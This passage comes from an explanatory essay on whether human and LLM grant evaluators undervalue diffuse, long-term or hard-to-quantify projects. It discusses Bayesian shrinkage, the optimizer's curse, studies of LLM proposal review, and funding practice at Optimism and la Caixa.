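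The usual reply is that there is a correct exchange rate between comfort and health, and the funder is only unsure what it is because it is hard to find. The funder also has to spend the money somehow, and any choice it makes looks as though it used some exchange rate. Someone who thinks comfort and health are incommensurable can accept this and still deny that one choice commits the funder to the same rate next time.

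If some values can't be measured on a common scale, an evaluator can still rule out a project that is worse than another in every respect, but it can't honestly put the rest in a single order. It could give the funder a shortlist and leave people to choose from it or split the money.

### When a low score is right

A low score may sometimes be justified, because projects whose benefits are hard to measure may be less good than they seem, and a careful evaluator should take this into account. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, makes this case in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, even though its average is lower.

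The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards an average, most strongly when there is little evidence.

For grants, the evaluator starts with a prior, which is what it expects of a project before it measures anything. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then

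adjusted value = prior mean + [prior SD² ÷ (prior SD² + error SD²)] × (measured value − prior mean)

where SD stands for standard deviation. Say that projects of some type are worth 10 on average, with an SD of 5, and that one of them measures 20. If the error in the measurement has an SD of 5, the adjusted value is 15. If the error has an SD of 15, the adjusted value is 11. The evaluator has good reason to score the second project lower, even though both measured 20 and it has nothing against diffuse or long-term benefits.

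But 11 is only a best guess. Under the same assumptions, there is still about a 20% chance that the noisy project is worth more than 15. If a better measurement is cheap, the funder should probably buy one before rejecting the project. If the evaluator reports only the 11, the funder can't tell how uncertain the estimate is or that a better measurement might be worth buying.

GiveWell applied the same reasoning to extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and a claimed benefit of X is so rough that its error has an SD of X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so larger claims count for less: a claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim, and on a bell-curve prior that makes huge benefits practically impossible. If a few projects really do thousands of times as much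 good as the average, the formula will score them near zero, along with the exaggerated claims.

### When noise helps a project

Many evaluators choose the option with the highest estimate without shrinking any of the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that they should expect disappointment, because even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high by chance. If three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have an SD of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be about 2, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

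The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment in their simulations from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart. When they are 3 apart, it is 0.07.

If some estimates are noisier than others, the curse also affects which type of project gets picked. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 interventions whose true effects came from the same distribution, with an SD of 100 lives per million dollars. The error SD was 50 for 15 "grounded" interventions and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Ranking by raw estimates picked a speculative intervention 93% of the time, although the best grounded candidate was usually the better choice. Ignoring the speculative interventions saved nearly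 twice as many lives. When titotal applied the shrinkage formula, the evaluator picked a grounded intervention 90% of the time and saved the most lives.

So measurement error can work for or against a project, depending on the decision rule. Go back to the projects worth 10 on average with an SD of 5, and compare a group whose errors have an SD of 5 with a group whose errors have an SD of 15. The groups are equally good, and in each of them 16% of projects are truly worth more than 15. Here are the shares that would get funded under three rules:

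| Rule for funding a project | Error SD of 5 | Error SD of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate above 15 | 24% | 38% |
| Estimate significantly above zero | 51% | 11% |
| Adjusted value above 15 | 8% | 0.08% |

Ranking on raw estimates favours the noisy group, and the other two rules favour the well-measured group. Under the last rule, the well-measured projects are about 100 times as likely to be funded. The evaluator's adjusted values are right on average for both groups, so it isn't biased in the statistical sense. But it can't tell which of the noisy projects are good, so it gives nearly all of them a score close to 10, which is too low to win a grant.

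The raw ranking helps a hard-to-measure project only if somebody has produced a large, uncertain number for it, such as a start-up's forecast of a billion users. The hospice chaplain's comfort box contains a zero, so there is no noisy estimate that might come out high. The same evaluator can therefore overrate a speculative project whose applicant makes bold forecasts and underrate the chaplain, who makes none.

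### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage works perfectly in titotal's simulation because the program uses the true spreads of effects and errors. An organisation with plenty of data can come close to this. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reported that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. A funder of public goods never observes the true effects, so it has to estimate both spreads from very little data.

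An evaluator that uses a prior also has to decide which projects count as similar. GiveWell asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and noted that nobody has those averages. Choices about the prior can change a ranking. When BeerAdvocate reduced the weight of its prior, little-known beers with high ratings overtook the famous ones that had dominated its list.

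The spread of the prior matters as much as its mean. titotal stresses that the discount depends on the ratio of the error to the true variation between projects. If long-term projects have an error SD of 15 but their true worth also varies by an SD of 15, a measured value of 20 should shrink to 15, not 11. An evaluator that judges long-term projects by the narrow prior for ordinary projects will underrate the best ones.

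The funder's own record is the most obvious source for a prior, but using it can bring the neglect back. If the evaluator sets a separate prior for each type of project and counts only successes that somebody measured, maintenance of software libraries will look like a type that rarely succeeds. Suppose this lowers its prior mean from 10 to 2 and its SD from 5 to 2. The library measured at 20 with an error SD of 15 then gets an adjusted value of 2.3 instead of 11. The funder turns down most libraries as a result, so its record gains few new successes of that type and the low prior seems right.

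Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the proposal that philanthropists solve the curse with a Bayesian correction of this kind. titotal still favours some correction but admits that it adds its own errors and could make matters worse. In particular, errors that similar projects share weaken the curse, so an evaluator that ignores them will correct too much.

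GiveWell already adjusts some of its estimates by judgement. According to titotal, it multiplies the benefit of deworming found in studies by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. A further correction for the curse would partly double-count this doubt. But titotal suspects that GiveWell still examines each charity on its own and doesn't fully allow for the effect of choosing the best-looking ones.

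### The dispute over measurability in effective altruism

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether their methods favour what they can measure. When Gabriel wrote his paper making this criticism, all but one of the top charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended worked on neglected tropical diseases, a field with plenty of randomised trials. He worried that the movement was overlooking campaigns and other political work, and was damaging the reputation of organisations that couldn't prove their worth with this kind of evidence.

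His most concrete example is trade. By the estimates he cites, trade protectionism costs people in the world's poorest countries about $100 billion a year. A campaign with a one in a thousand chance of reducing that by 1% would be worth $1 million a year on average. If the chance were one in a million, the campaign would be worth only $1,000 a year. No trial could detect either chance, and much of the dispute is about what to do when nobody can tell the two cases apart.

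Other critics see a more fundamental problem than a shortage of data. Zuolo, in *Beyond Moral Efficiency*, argues that effective altruists understand effectiveness as efficiency, and he connects this with the complaint that they can't support structural change. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, discusses the objection that the movement neglects work on large institutions, finds one recent version of it unconvincing, and offers another. *Is Our Focus on Measurement Limiting Our Impact?* raises a similar worry from inside the movement. It compares saving 100 lives for certain with funding an unproven project that might save 100,000. On a simple calculation, the unproven project is better if its chance of success is above 0.1%. The essay concludes that a system that repeatedly rejects such opportunities because they are uncertain may not be fully rational.

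Defenders of measurement can reasonably object that the 0.1% in that calculation is a guess, and that a donor who looks through enough speculative projects will find some for which the guess is far too high. GiveWell also worries that if donors followed raw estimates, a charity would do best to announce an impressive goal and publish nothing about its results. *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy* adds that intuition predicts a charity's performance very poorly, and that charities can differ in effectiveness by a factor of 100. It argues that measurement matters even more in work for animals, because safeguards that depend on representing the beneficiaries aren't available.

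The incentive argument is strongest for charities that could measure their results but choose not to. It is much weaker for the maintainer of a software library who can't count her users. If donors mark both down equally, the charity has a reason to collect evidence, but the library only loses funding.

Giving What We Can's *Do effective altruists only value short-term, measurable outcomes?* (2021) calls this charge a misconception, and says that many effective altruists care about outcomes that are harder to measure and support work towards systemic change. Gabriel acknowledges that the movement has responded to the criticism. GiveWell formally distanced itself from the DALY and said that it preferred conclusions with several unrelated lines of support. The Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making group that grew out of the movement, used natural experiments to judge that campaigning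 for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective. Natural experiments compare places or groups that happened to receive different treatment, so researchers don't need to withhold anything from anyone.

Both sides could accept the shrinkage formula and still disagree about which projects to fund. A critic who thinks political campaigns vary enormously in value, with a few worth more than all the bed nets in the world, should use a wide prior and take a promising estimate seriously, while someone who thinks most campaigns achieve very little should use a narrow prior and mostly ignore the estimate. The campaigns that people have evaluated are weak evidence about which prior is right, since they tend to be the ones with quick and visible results. A funder could learn more by funding a random selection of hard-to-measure projects and following them for much longer than a normal grant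 round.

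## Do human and AI evaluators show this neglect when tested?

Human evaluators are the benchmark for AI ones and a possible source of the models' biases. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using human feedback, so a model can pick up a bias that nobody meant to teach it.

### People favour whatever has a number

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 preregistered experiments on how people treat numbers, with 9,303 participants in the main paper and 13,936 in its supplement. Participants chose between options that were each better in one respect and worse in another. The researchers randomly varied which respect they described with a number and which with words or a picture, and tried to keep the information the same.

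In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel. Hotel Luxe had a higher rating and a higher price than Hotel Milton. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers. Chang and colleagues report an effect size of h = 0.379, where h measures the gap between two percentages and, by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

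Twenty of the experiments showed this pattern, which Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation, and the other ruled out a rival explanation. The pattern appeared when people chose between public works projects, when they gave real money to charities, and when they saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it.

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to ease of comparison. People can see at once from two numbers which option is better and by how much, while comparing two descriptions takes more work. The effect shrank when the researchers made the numbers harder to process. It was also weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers, although actual skill with numbers made no such difference. A test with restaurants counts against another explanation, that people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important. About as many people rated cost as more important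 than travel time when cost was given as a number (72.4%) as when travel time was (76.4%).

A committee comparing the app with libxml2 faces a similar choice, because it sees the app's users as a number and the library's importance as a paragraph. If the experimental results apply here, the committee will lean towards the app even if its members care just as much about what the library does. Quantification fixation would instead help the library if its maintainer could count the products that depend on her code and the app's maker had only testimonials. In an experiment on promoting employees, people who saw one attribute as a number and the other in words chose differently from groups who saw both in words or both as numbers. A funder might therefore reduce the effect by describing both projects' benefits in the same format.

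Every attribute in these experiments could have been given a number, but nobody has an agreed number for the comfort a hospice chaplain gives. A real committee often compares a precise claim with a vague one, and it can be reasonable to give the vague one less weight. None of the eight experiments in the main paper used grant proposals.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by novel proposals happening to get harsher reviewers. But the novel proposals may have been weaker on average, so the study doesn't show that they deserved higher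 scores. Novel projects also aren't necessarily diffuse, long-term or hard to quantify, though reviewers have less of a track record to judge them by.

### How closely LLMs agree with reviewers

Most tests of LLMs on grant proposals measure how closely their rankings match those of experts, usually with a rank correlation. In the study of 2,267 British applications, Thelwall and colleagues got the best results from Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores.

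That is slightly higher than the 0.24 between one reviewer and another, but the two figures aren't comparable, because an average of several reviewers contains less random error than one reviewer's score and is easier to match. Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, a little below 0.24.

The gap was larger for the panellists who make the final recommendations. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panellists, while panellists' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with one another. Part of this gap arose because the panellists had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, and Gemma wasn't given them. Gemma was also given only two parts of each application, the vision and the approach. If the reviewers' average is correct, a funder that used Gemma to pick the better of two proposals would be right between 57% and 61% of the time,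 compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found something similar for 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The best correlation between an LLM's scores and the experts' was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. The model got that result from titles and summaries alone, and did worse with the full text. The LLMs' scores also correlated more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts' (0.22). The LLMs' scores seem to share some patterns that the experts' scores don't, so averaging several models' scores may not remove a bias.

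Confidentiality limits all of this work because funders are reluctant to send proposals to an outside company. Researchers have therefore mostly used models small enough to run on their own machines, and larger models might agree with experts more closely.

### Why agreement says little about bias

The Swedish applications are famous because their human scores were biased. Sandström and Thelwall recount that Wennerås and Wold (1997) found women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would reproduce the bias. Sandström and Thelwall removed the applicants' personal details before the models read the proposals, but a model that ignored an applicant's sex would agree less with the reviewers because it was fairer.

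The same is true of slow projects, and a hypothetical example shows how little we can learn from a correlation. Suppose that half of all proposals are slow, and that slow proposals are as good as quick ones on average. Each reviewer's score is the proposal's true value plus a random error, which is large enough that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24. An LLM makes errors of the same size. A biased evaluator also subtracts one standard deviation of true value from the score of every slow proposal. The funder uses the LLM's scores and funds the top 20%.

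| Who marks slow proposals down | Correlation between LLM and reviewer | Quick proposals funded | Slow proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.24 | 20% | 20% |
| The LLM only | 0.23 | 27% | 13% |
| The LLM and the reviewers | 0.28 | 27% | 13% |

A bias that halves a slow proposal's chances relative to a quick one lowers an LLM's correlation with human reviewers by only 0.01. If the reviewers share the bias, the correlation rises, so a funder that chose its LLM by agreement with past reviewers would prefer the biased model.

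Averaging more scores from the same model reduces random error but not the deduction for slowness, so the deduction has more influence on which proposals get funded. If averaging cut the variance of the LLM's random error to a third, the funder in this example would fund 29% of quick proposals and 11% of slow ones.

### What LLM reviewers notice in a proposal

Researchers can test an LLM without relying on human reviewers by changing a proposal and seeing whether the LLM reacts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real computer science proposals in 42 ways, such as inflating budgets, removing key staff and deleting explanations of abbreviations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, then reviewed each version, and three other models judged whether the review criticised the planted flaw.

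The reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. A system that reviewed the proposal section by section scored 0.29, where 1 means catching every flaw. A system that read the whole proposal at once scored 0.17, as did a panel of five simulated reviewers with different priorities. The systems scored highest, at 0.41, when Thorne and colleagues altered the funding call so that the proposal no longer fitted it. They scored lowest on flaws in clarity, at about 0.06.

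Some of the edits come close to testing for undervaluation. In one type, Thorne and colleagues replaced numbers with vague words, changing "a survey of 1,250 participants in 15 countries" to a survey of many participants in several countries. This edit seems to belong to the clarity group, which the reviews rarely criticized. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that LLMs give numbers little weight, because a model can lower a score without mentioning the reason. Thorne and colleagues report detection rates for groups of edits, not how much scores changed when the numbers were removed.

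Other edits changed or removed the proposal's claims about its short-term and long-term impact. In the published examples, the "short-term" version describes a minor refinement and the "long-term" version a fundamental shift, so the edit changes the size of the benefit rather than its timing. The section-by-section system caught 30% of the impact flaws, and the whole-proposal system caught 4%. A reviewer that doesn't notice when long-term outcomes are missing may not have given them much weight when they were there. This is only weak evidence, because the impact flaws also include edits unrelated to time, such as replacing the people who would benefit with irrelevant ones.

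Thorne and colleagues also compared the models' comments with those of experienced reviewers. The models raised more specific points about compliance, such as data protection rules and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers were more likely to say in general terms that the ethics were adequate. The researchers conclude that LLM feedback tends towards checking compliance rather than judging the proposal as a whole. This resembles Owocki's worry, since compliance is easier to check than a project's worth. But the finding is about comments, and a comment on data protection may have little effect on a score.

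The instructions an LLM receives may matter as much as the model. Thorne and colleagues included the funder's rule that reviewers must not use journal metrics or personal metrics as a substitute for assessing an applicant's contributions, so their LLM was told not to rely on metrics in one of the ways that Owocki feared. Thelwall and colleagues gave their models criteria for engineering proposals that included whether the work is timely and whether the proposal identifies who might benefit. Applicants may struggle to name the beneficiaries of a project with diffuse benefits. The criteria accept indirect benefits, but an LLM that marked such a project down might be following its instructions correctly.

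### When an LLM decides what people get to read

Funders could use LLMs to screen applications before experts see them, as la Caixa does, with a human check. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, using 959 proposals to a national programme in India, 323 of which a committee had selected for expert review. The researchers had an unnamed LLM judge whether each proposal's objectives fitted the call, and compared its judgments with those of a simple filter based on hand-picked keywords.

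| | Keyword filter | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals that it kept | 255 (79%) | 148 (46%) |
| Selected proposals that it rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected proposals that it kept | 115 | 96 |

The LLM would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that screening out a good proposal is a more serious error than letting a weak one through, because experts can still reject the weak one later, but nobody looks again at a proposal that the screen has removed.

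The researchers designed the LLM system to be conservative and added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, so the comparison doesn't show that LLMs are bad at screening in general. A different prompt or a stronger model might have kept many more proposals. The committee was judging whether a proposal fitted the call's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology, and a proposal can be valuable without fitting them.

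To test for undervaluation, it would be most useful to know what shares of the 175 projects the LLM wrongly rejected were slow, diffuse or hard to quantify, but Nagarajappa and colleagues don't classify them that way. An LLM that rejects good proposals at random wastes opportunities but doesn't neglect any particular type of project. To learn which kind of error its own screen makes, a funder could send a random sample of rejected proposals to experts.

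### Topics that score high and low

There is more evidence on published papers, because researchers can get hold of them without a funder's permission. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. He used the quality criteria of Britain's national research assessment, which are rigour, originality and significance. He then checked which words appeared more often in the titles and abstracts of the higher-scoring half. These are some of his results for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model that Thorne and colleagues used:

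| Word or symbol | Articles in the higher-scoring half | Articles in the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| p (as in p-value) | 20.1% | 28.3% |
| ± | 4.8% | 9.4% |

Research on viruses, genes and cells tended to score high, while research with surveys, patients or students tended to score low. Some journals may publish better work than others, so Thelwall repeated the analysis within each journal and found that many of the differences remained.

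The lower scores could still reflect quality. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so he couldn't tell whether the model undervalued surveys or the surveys were weaker. In Britain's 2021 assessment, human experts also seemed to give lower scores to qualitative research and research on education. The LLM may have learned the experts' preferences, which may be right or wrong. An earlier study that Thelwall describes used the average quality score of each author's department as a rough human benchmark. Compared with that benchmark, ChatGPT-4o mini scored theoretical biology relatively high and clinical studies with patients relatively low, though a department's average is a poor guide to the quality of any one article.

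Thelwall's two models disagreed systematically about how topics compare, so at least one of them was biased. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to virus research, and Gemma 3 27B to machine learning. The scores for some topics also shifted when a model read the full text instead of the abstract.

If anything, these results count against Owocki's claim about long-term projects. Discoveries about genes and cells usually take longer to help anyone than studies of patients do, yet they scored higher. The evidence on numbers is mixed. Abstracts with p-values and ± signs scored badly, though we might expect them to score well if LLMs rewarded numbers for their own sake. But in some journals, terms from more advanced statistics, such as "regression" and "confidence", were associated with higher scores. These terms mark different kinds of study, so the results don't isolate the effect of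 including numbers.

Researchers often use surveys and interviews to study things that have no natural unit, such as what patients think of their care, so low scores for survey research could hurt some hard-to-quantify work. But the words "qualitative", "interviews" and "long-term" were each associated with higher scores in one journal.

Thelwall cautions against overstating the importance of LLM biases, since human reviewers probably have biases too. But he thinks decisions would probably be more biased overall if one model made them all than if a range of experts did. Experts presumably have different biases, which may partly cancel out across a large pool of reviewers, whereas a single model would apply the same bias to every applicant. Researchers who learned of that bias might also change their topics, and he gives the example of someone who abandons survey research after reading his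 article.

### Disruptive papers

The studies so far compare LLMs with reviewers or with each other. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared scores with later outcomes for papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes peer reviews, mostly for computer science conferences. The outcomes, available for a subset of the papers, included citations and a disruption index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. It scores low if later papers cite both, which suggests that it developed existing ideas.

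Human reviewers and LLMs both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers, meaning those that would change the direction of a field. The correlation between score and disruption was −0.09 for human reviewers and −0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most negative of the nine models. The same model's scores had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over the next five years, compared with 0.14 for the human reviewers. So the model was somewhat better than people at favouring papers that would soon be cited, but somewhat worse at favouring disruptive ones.

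This is the closest evidence that an LLM might add to a neglect people already show. Akella and colleagues note that disruptive work often takes longer to be recognised, which connects it with long-term benefits. But both correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.21 means that disruption accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the scores. The subset leaned towards high-impact papers, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. A high disruption index also doesn't make a paper valuable, because the index depends on citation patterns and not on whether the paper is right.

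Another problem with the citation comparison is that the model may have had hindsight that the original reviewers lacked. Five-year citation counts exist only for papers that are at least five years old, and the model is much newer than those papers, so its training text may have included later work that praised or built on them. An LLM that scores a new grant proposal has no such hindsight.

The results on novelty are harder to interpret. Akella and colleagues report that novelty correlates slightly positively with most models' scores and slightly negatively with human scores. The human result would fit what Boudreau and colleagues found. However, the underlying measure normally gives low values to unusual combinations of references, so a positive correlation could mean that the models preferred familiar combinations.

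### Are LLMs impatient?

If LLMs preferred quick rewards in general, they might mark slow projects down without any instruction to do so. Psychologists measure this preference by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They often summarise the answers with a number, k, in the formula

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay in days)

A higher discount rate, k, means steeper discounting. People score about 0.013 on a common version of the test, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 now. Some LLMs reportedly score below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87, although their answers weren't consistent. By contrast, Goli and Singh (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were less patient than people. LLMs therefore don't seem to be inherently impatient, and a result for one model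 may not hold for another.

A low k also doesn't mean that a model would treat slow projects well. With a k of 0.005, $100 in a year is worth only $35 now, while at a discount rate of 7% a year it is worth $93. An evaluator that applied even this low k to grants would reject almost every project that pays off more than a few years from now. But there is little reason to think an LLM would do this, because choosing between two payments is very different from judging a proposal.

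### The test that would settle it

None of these studies isolated the effect on an LLM's score of how widely a proposal's benefits are spread, when they arrive, or whether they are quantified. Thorne and colleagues came closest, by editing numbers and impact claims. The evidence that LLMs undervalue these projects is therefore still indirect.

The design of the hotel experiment could be adapted to test whether an LLM favours numbers. A tester could write two proposals, one for an app with more users and one for a library on which more products depend. One version would give users as numbers and describe dependent products in words, and the other would do the reverse. If the LLM's preference shifted towards whichever project did better on the measure given in numbers, it would show quantification fixation. Deleting a number from one proposal is a weaker test because it also removes information,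 and a careful evaluator should react to that.

Delay is harder to test because a funder may have good reasons to value later benefits less. If the tester moves a benefit from year 2 to year 12 and changes nothing else, a 3% discount rate makes it worth about 26% less. The tester would have to state the funder's discount rate in the instructions and check whether the evaluator marked the benefit down by more than that rate implies. For diffuse benefits, the tester could compare a proposal that gives 10,000 people $100 each with one that gives a million people $1 each. The instructions would have to say that the funder values both totals equally. The two proposals would also need equally strong evidence, because an evaluator could reasonably doubt a benefit that is too small per person to detect.

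Such a test needs many repetitions because LLM scores are noisy. When Thorne and colleagues' whole-proposal system scored the same version repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a scale of 1 to 6. By the same formula as for the randomised trials, a tester would need about 310 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. Those reviews would cover only one proposal, so the tester would have to repeat the test with others.

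The tester should also vary the instructions. When Akella and colleagues rewrote their prompt to explain how to use the scoring scale and let the model reason for longer, GPT-OSS-120B's average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points out of 10. If a sentence of guidance about long-term benefits removed most of a bias against them, a funder could fix the problem easily.

Human reviewers would have to score the same proposals for comparison, but they are harder to test this way. An LLM can score each version of a proposal as if it had not seen the others, whereas a person who has read one version will recognise the altered copy. Each person can therefore review only one version, so the test needs a large group of reviewers.

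## What happened where formulas or AI models helped decide funding?

Some organisations have let formulas or AI models influence funding decisions. Optimism has used formulas to pay software projects since 2024, and the la Caixa Foundation uses language models to screen research proposals. In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) received a list of contracts that an LLM had marked as suitable for cancellation. These cases are messier than controlled tests, but they include conditions that tests leave out, such as missing records, rushed staff and people who can overrule the system.

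### Optimism's votes on metrics

In each round of Retro Funding, Optimism divides a fixed number of its own OP tokens among projects according to what each did for the network in a past period. In the third round, voters judged projects one by one, and the average voter spent 16 hours doing so. According to *Retro Funding 4*, a forum thread about the voting experience, the wide mix of projects and the lack of comparable metrics made it hard to base those votes on data. The payments were also fairly even. A voter explaining their choices in another thread, also titled *Retro Funding 4*, complained that many projects with twenty or fewer users had received 30,000 to 50,000 OP, while the largest of the network's applications got about 100,000.

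For the fourth round, in mid-2024, Optimism asked people to vote on metrics instead of projects. Open Source Observer's *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024) explains that voters chose and weighted metrics from a list of 16, and a formula applied their weights to roughly 200 projects. The metrics came from public data and included transaction fees and the number of "trusted users" (addresses that probably belong to real people). Voters couldn't directly raise a single project's payment, although some pointed out that a voter could pick metrics that favoured a particular project.

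The round paid out 10 million OP, with a cap of 500,000 per project. Optimism's retrospective, *Retro Funding 4*, reports that the top 20% of applicants received around 70% of the money. About 40 of the 200 projects therefore averaged 175,000 OP, while the other 160 averaged just under 19,000. The median payment was 13,000 OP, down from 45,000 in the third round.

The two rounds had different applicants, so comparing them doesn't show that money moved from infrastructure to popular apps. Optimism opened the 2024 round only to teams that had put their own programs, known as contracts, on its network, so a library like libxml2 wasn't eligible. *Joan's RPGF4 Reflections* quotes the design document's warning that metrics-based voting was viable only for "a subset of impact today".

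Some voters also wanted more uneven payments. The one who complained about the third round avoided every metric on a logarithmic scale, because such scales reduce the differences between projects. In Optimism's example, a project with 1,000 transactions gets half as much as one with 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, but a tenth as much on a linear scale. Optimism found that voters hadn't clearly understood this, so some may have voted for a distribution they didn't intend.

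The metrics also missed some indirect contributions from projects that could apply. Ten of the 16 metrics relied on the trusted-user count. Some apps use account abstraction, which typically creates a new address for each user. Because a new address has no history to distinguish it from a bot's, most account-abstraction transactions didn't qualify.

The formula also credited activity to whoever had deployed the contract, so if a team built a better website for using somebody else's contract, the contract's owner got the credit. Artists who released work through platforms such as Zora and Sound.xyz couldn't claim it as theirs either, although both platforms shared part of their rewards with artists.

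Software dependencies have a similar problem. *A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum's Open Source Infrastructure* (sejalrekhan97 and devansh76, 2025) gives the example of Curve, an exchange that relies heavily on a programming language called Vyper. A more secure Vyper makes Curve more secure, but Curve has no easy way to fund Vyper. A rule that credits whoever deploys the contract would give Vyper no credit for transactions on Curve, because all of it would go to Curve.

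Optimism wanted to reward some of this work but lacked the records to do it. The bonus for open-source code, which voters included on 80% of ballots, had the same weakness. An audit found problems such as conflicting licences or missing code in 20 of the 94 projects that qualified.

Optimism concluded that the approach was promising but had many shortcomings. Of the voters it surveyed, 71% thought the metrics measured impact more accurately than the earlier reviews of individual projects did. Voting now took two hours. Voters' main complaint was the lack of a "human touch". Optimism doubted that having many voters quickly choose the metrics they liked was enough analysis to set the right incentives. It decided to investigate how to bring in human judgement and how to measure account abstraction, websites and open-source code.

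In the 2025 season, people voted on scoring algorithms instead. In *Part 2* of his review of the season, Carl Cervone of Open Source Observer reported that 200 of 325 applicants received funding from a budget of 8 million OP for applications on the network. The top recipients included well-known exchanges such as Uniswap, as well as ERC-4337 Account Abstraction, the technology whose users the 2024 metrics had mostly missed. This suggests a funder can fix this kind of gap within about a year, although the ranking doesn't show which change to the formula made the difference.

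Developer tools had their own round that season, so the formula for applications was not used to compare an exchange with a library. The split in funding between applications and developer tools depended on the budgets people set for the two rounds.

Paying after the fact creates a different problem for slow projects, which can still be rewarded in a later round but need somebody to pay for the work until then. When sejalrekhan97 and devansh76 proposed that Ethereum organisations fund their dependencies, using Deep Funding or other methods to set the weights, one commenter objected that looking only at past data would fund "the past, not the future". Another cited Viem, a newer library that, with support from the company Paradigm, was gaining on an established rival. He doubted that existing funding models could have identified it early.

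### la Caixa's screen for weak proposals

The la Caixa Foundation's health programme gives biomedical researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €500,000, or up to €1 million for a group of organisations. It gets 500 to 700 applications a year and rejects well over 90% of them. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the foundation uses AI to help screen out weak proposals before peer review. They all work for the foundation or its contractors, but they are fairly open about the screening's mistakes.

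The screen uses three small language models that classify text rather than generate it. The foundation trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and reviewers' scores, which ranged from 1 to 8. For the 2023 round, a score below 5.54 put a proposal in the bottom class. The screen flags a new proposal only if all three models place it in that class. Two experienced evaluators then briefly check it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review. Otherwise, the foundation rejects it. Sandström and Thelwall describe this as agreement between an LLM and two reviewers, but it requires agreement among three models and two people.

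The models learned which texts resemble earlier proposals with low scores, without being given any criteria for good research, so their proxy objective is the judgement of past reviewers. The foundation warned its evaluators that the models might flag a good proposal for being unusual or innovative, and told them it was their job to recognise its value. Before the trial, it also checked the earlier reviews for systematic bias, for example by gender or geography, and found none. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues don't report a similar check for slow or diffuse projects.

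Their paper covers two rounds, and Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for a later one:

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by evaluators | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26% of those flagged) | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
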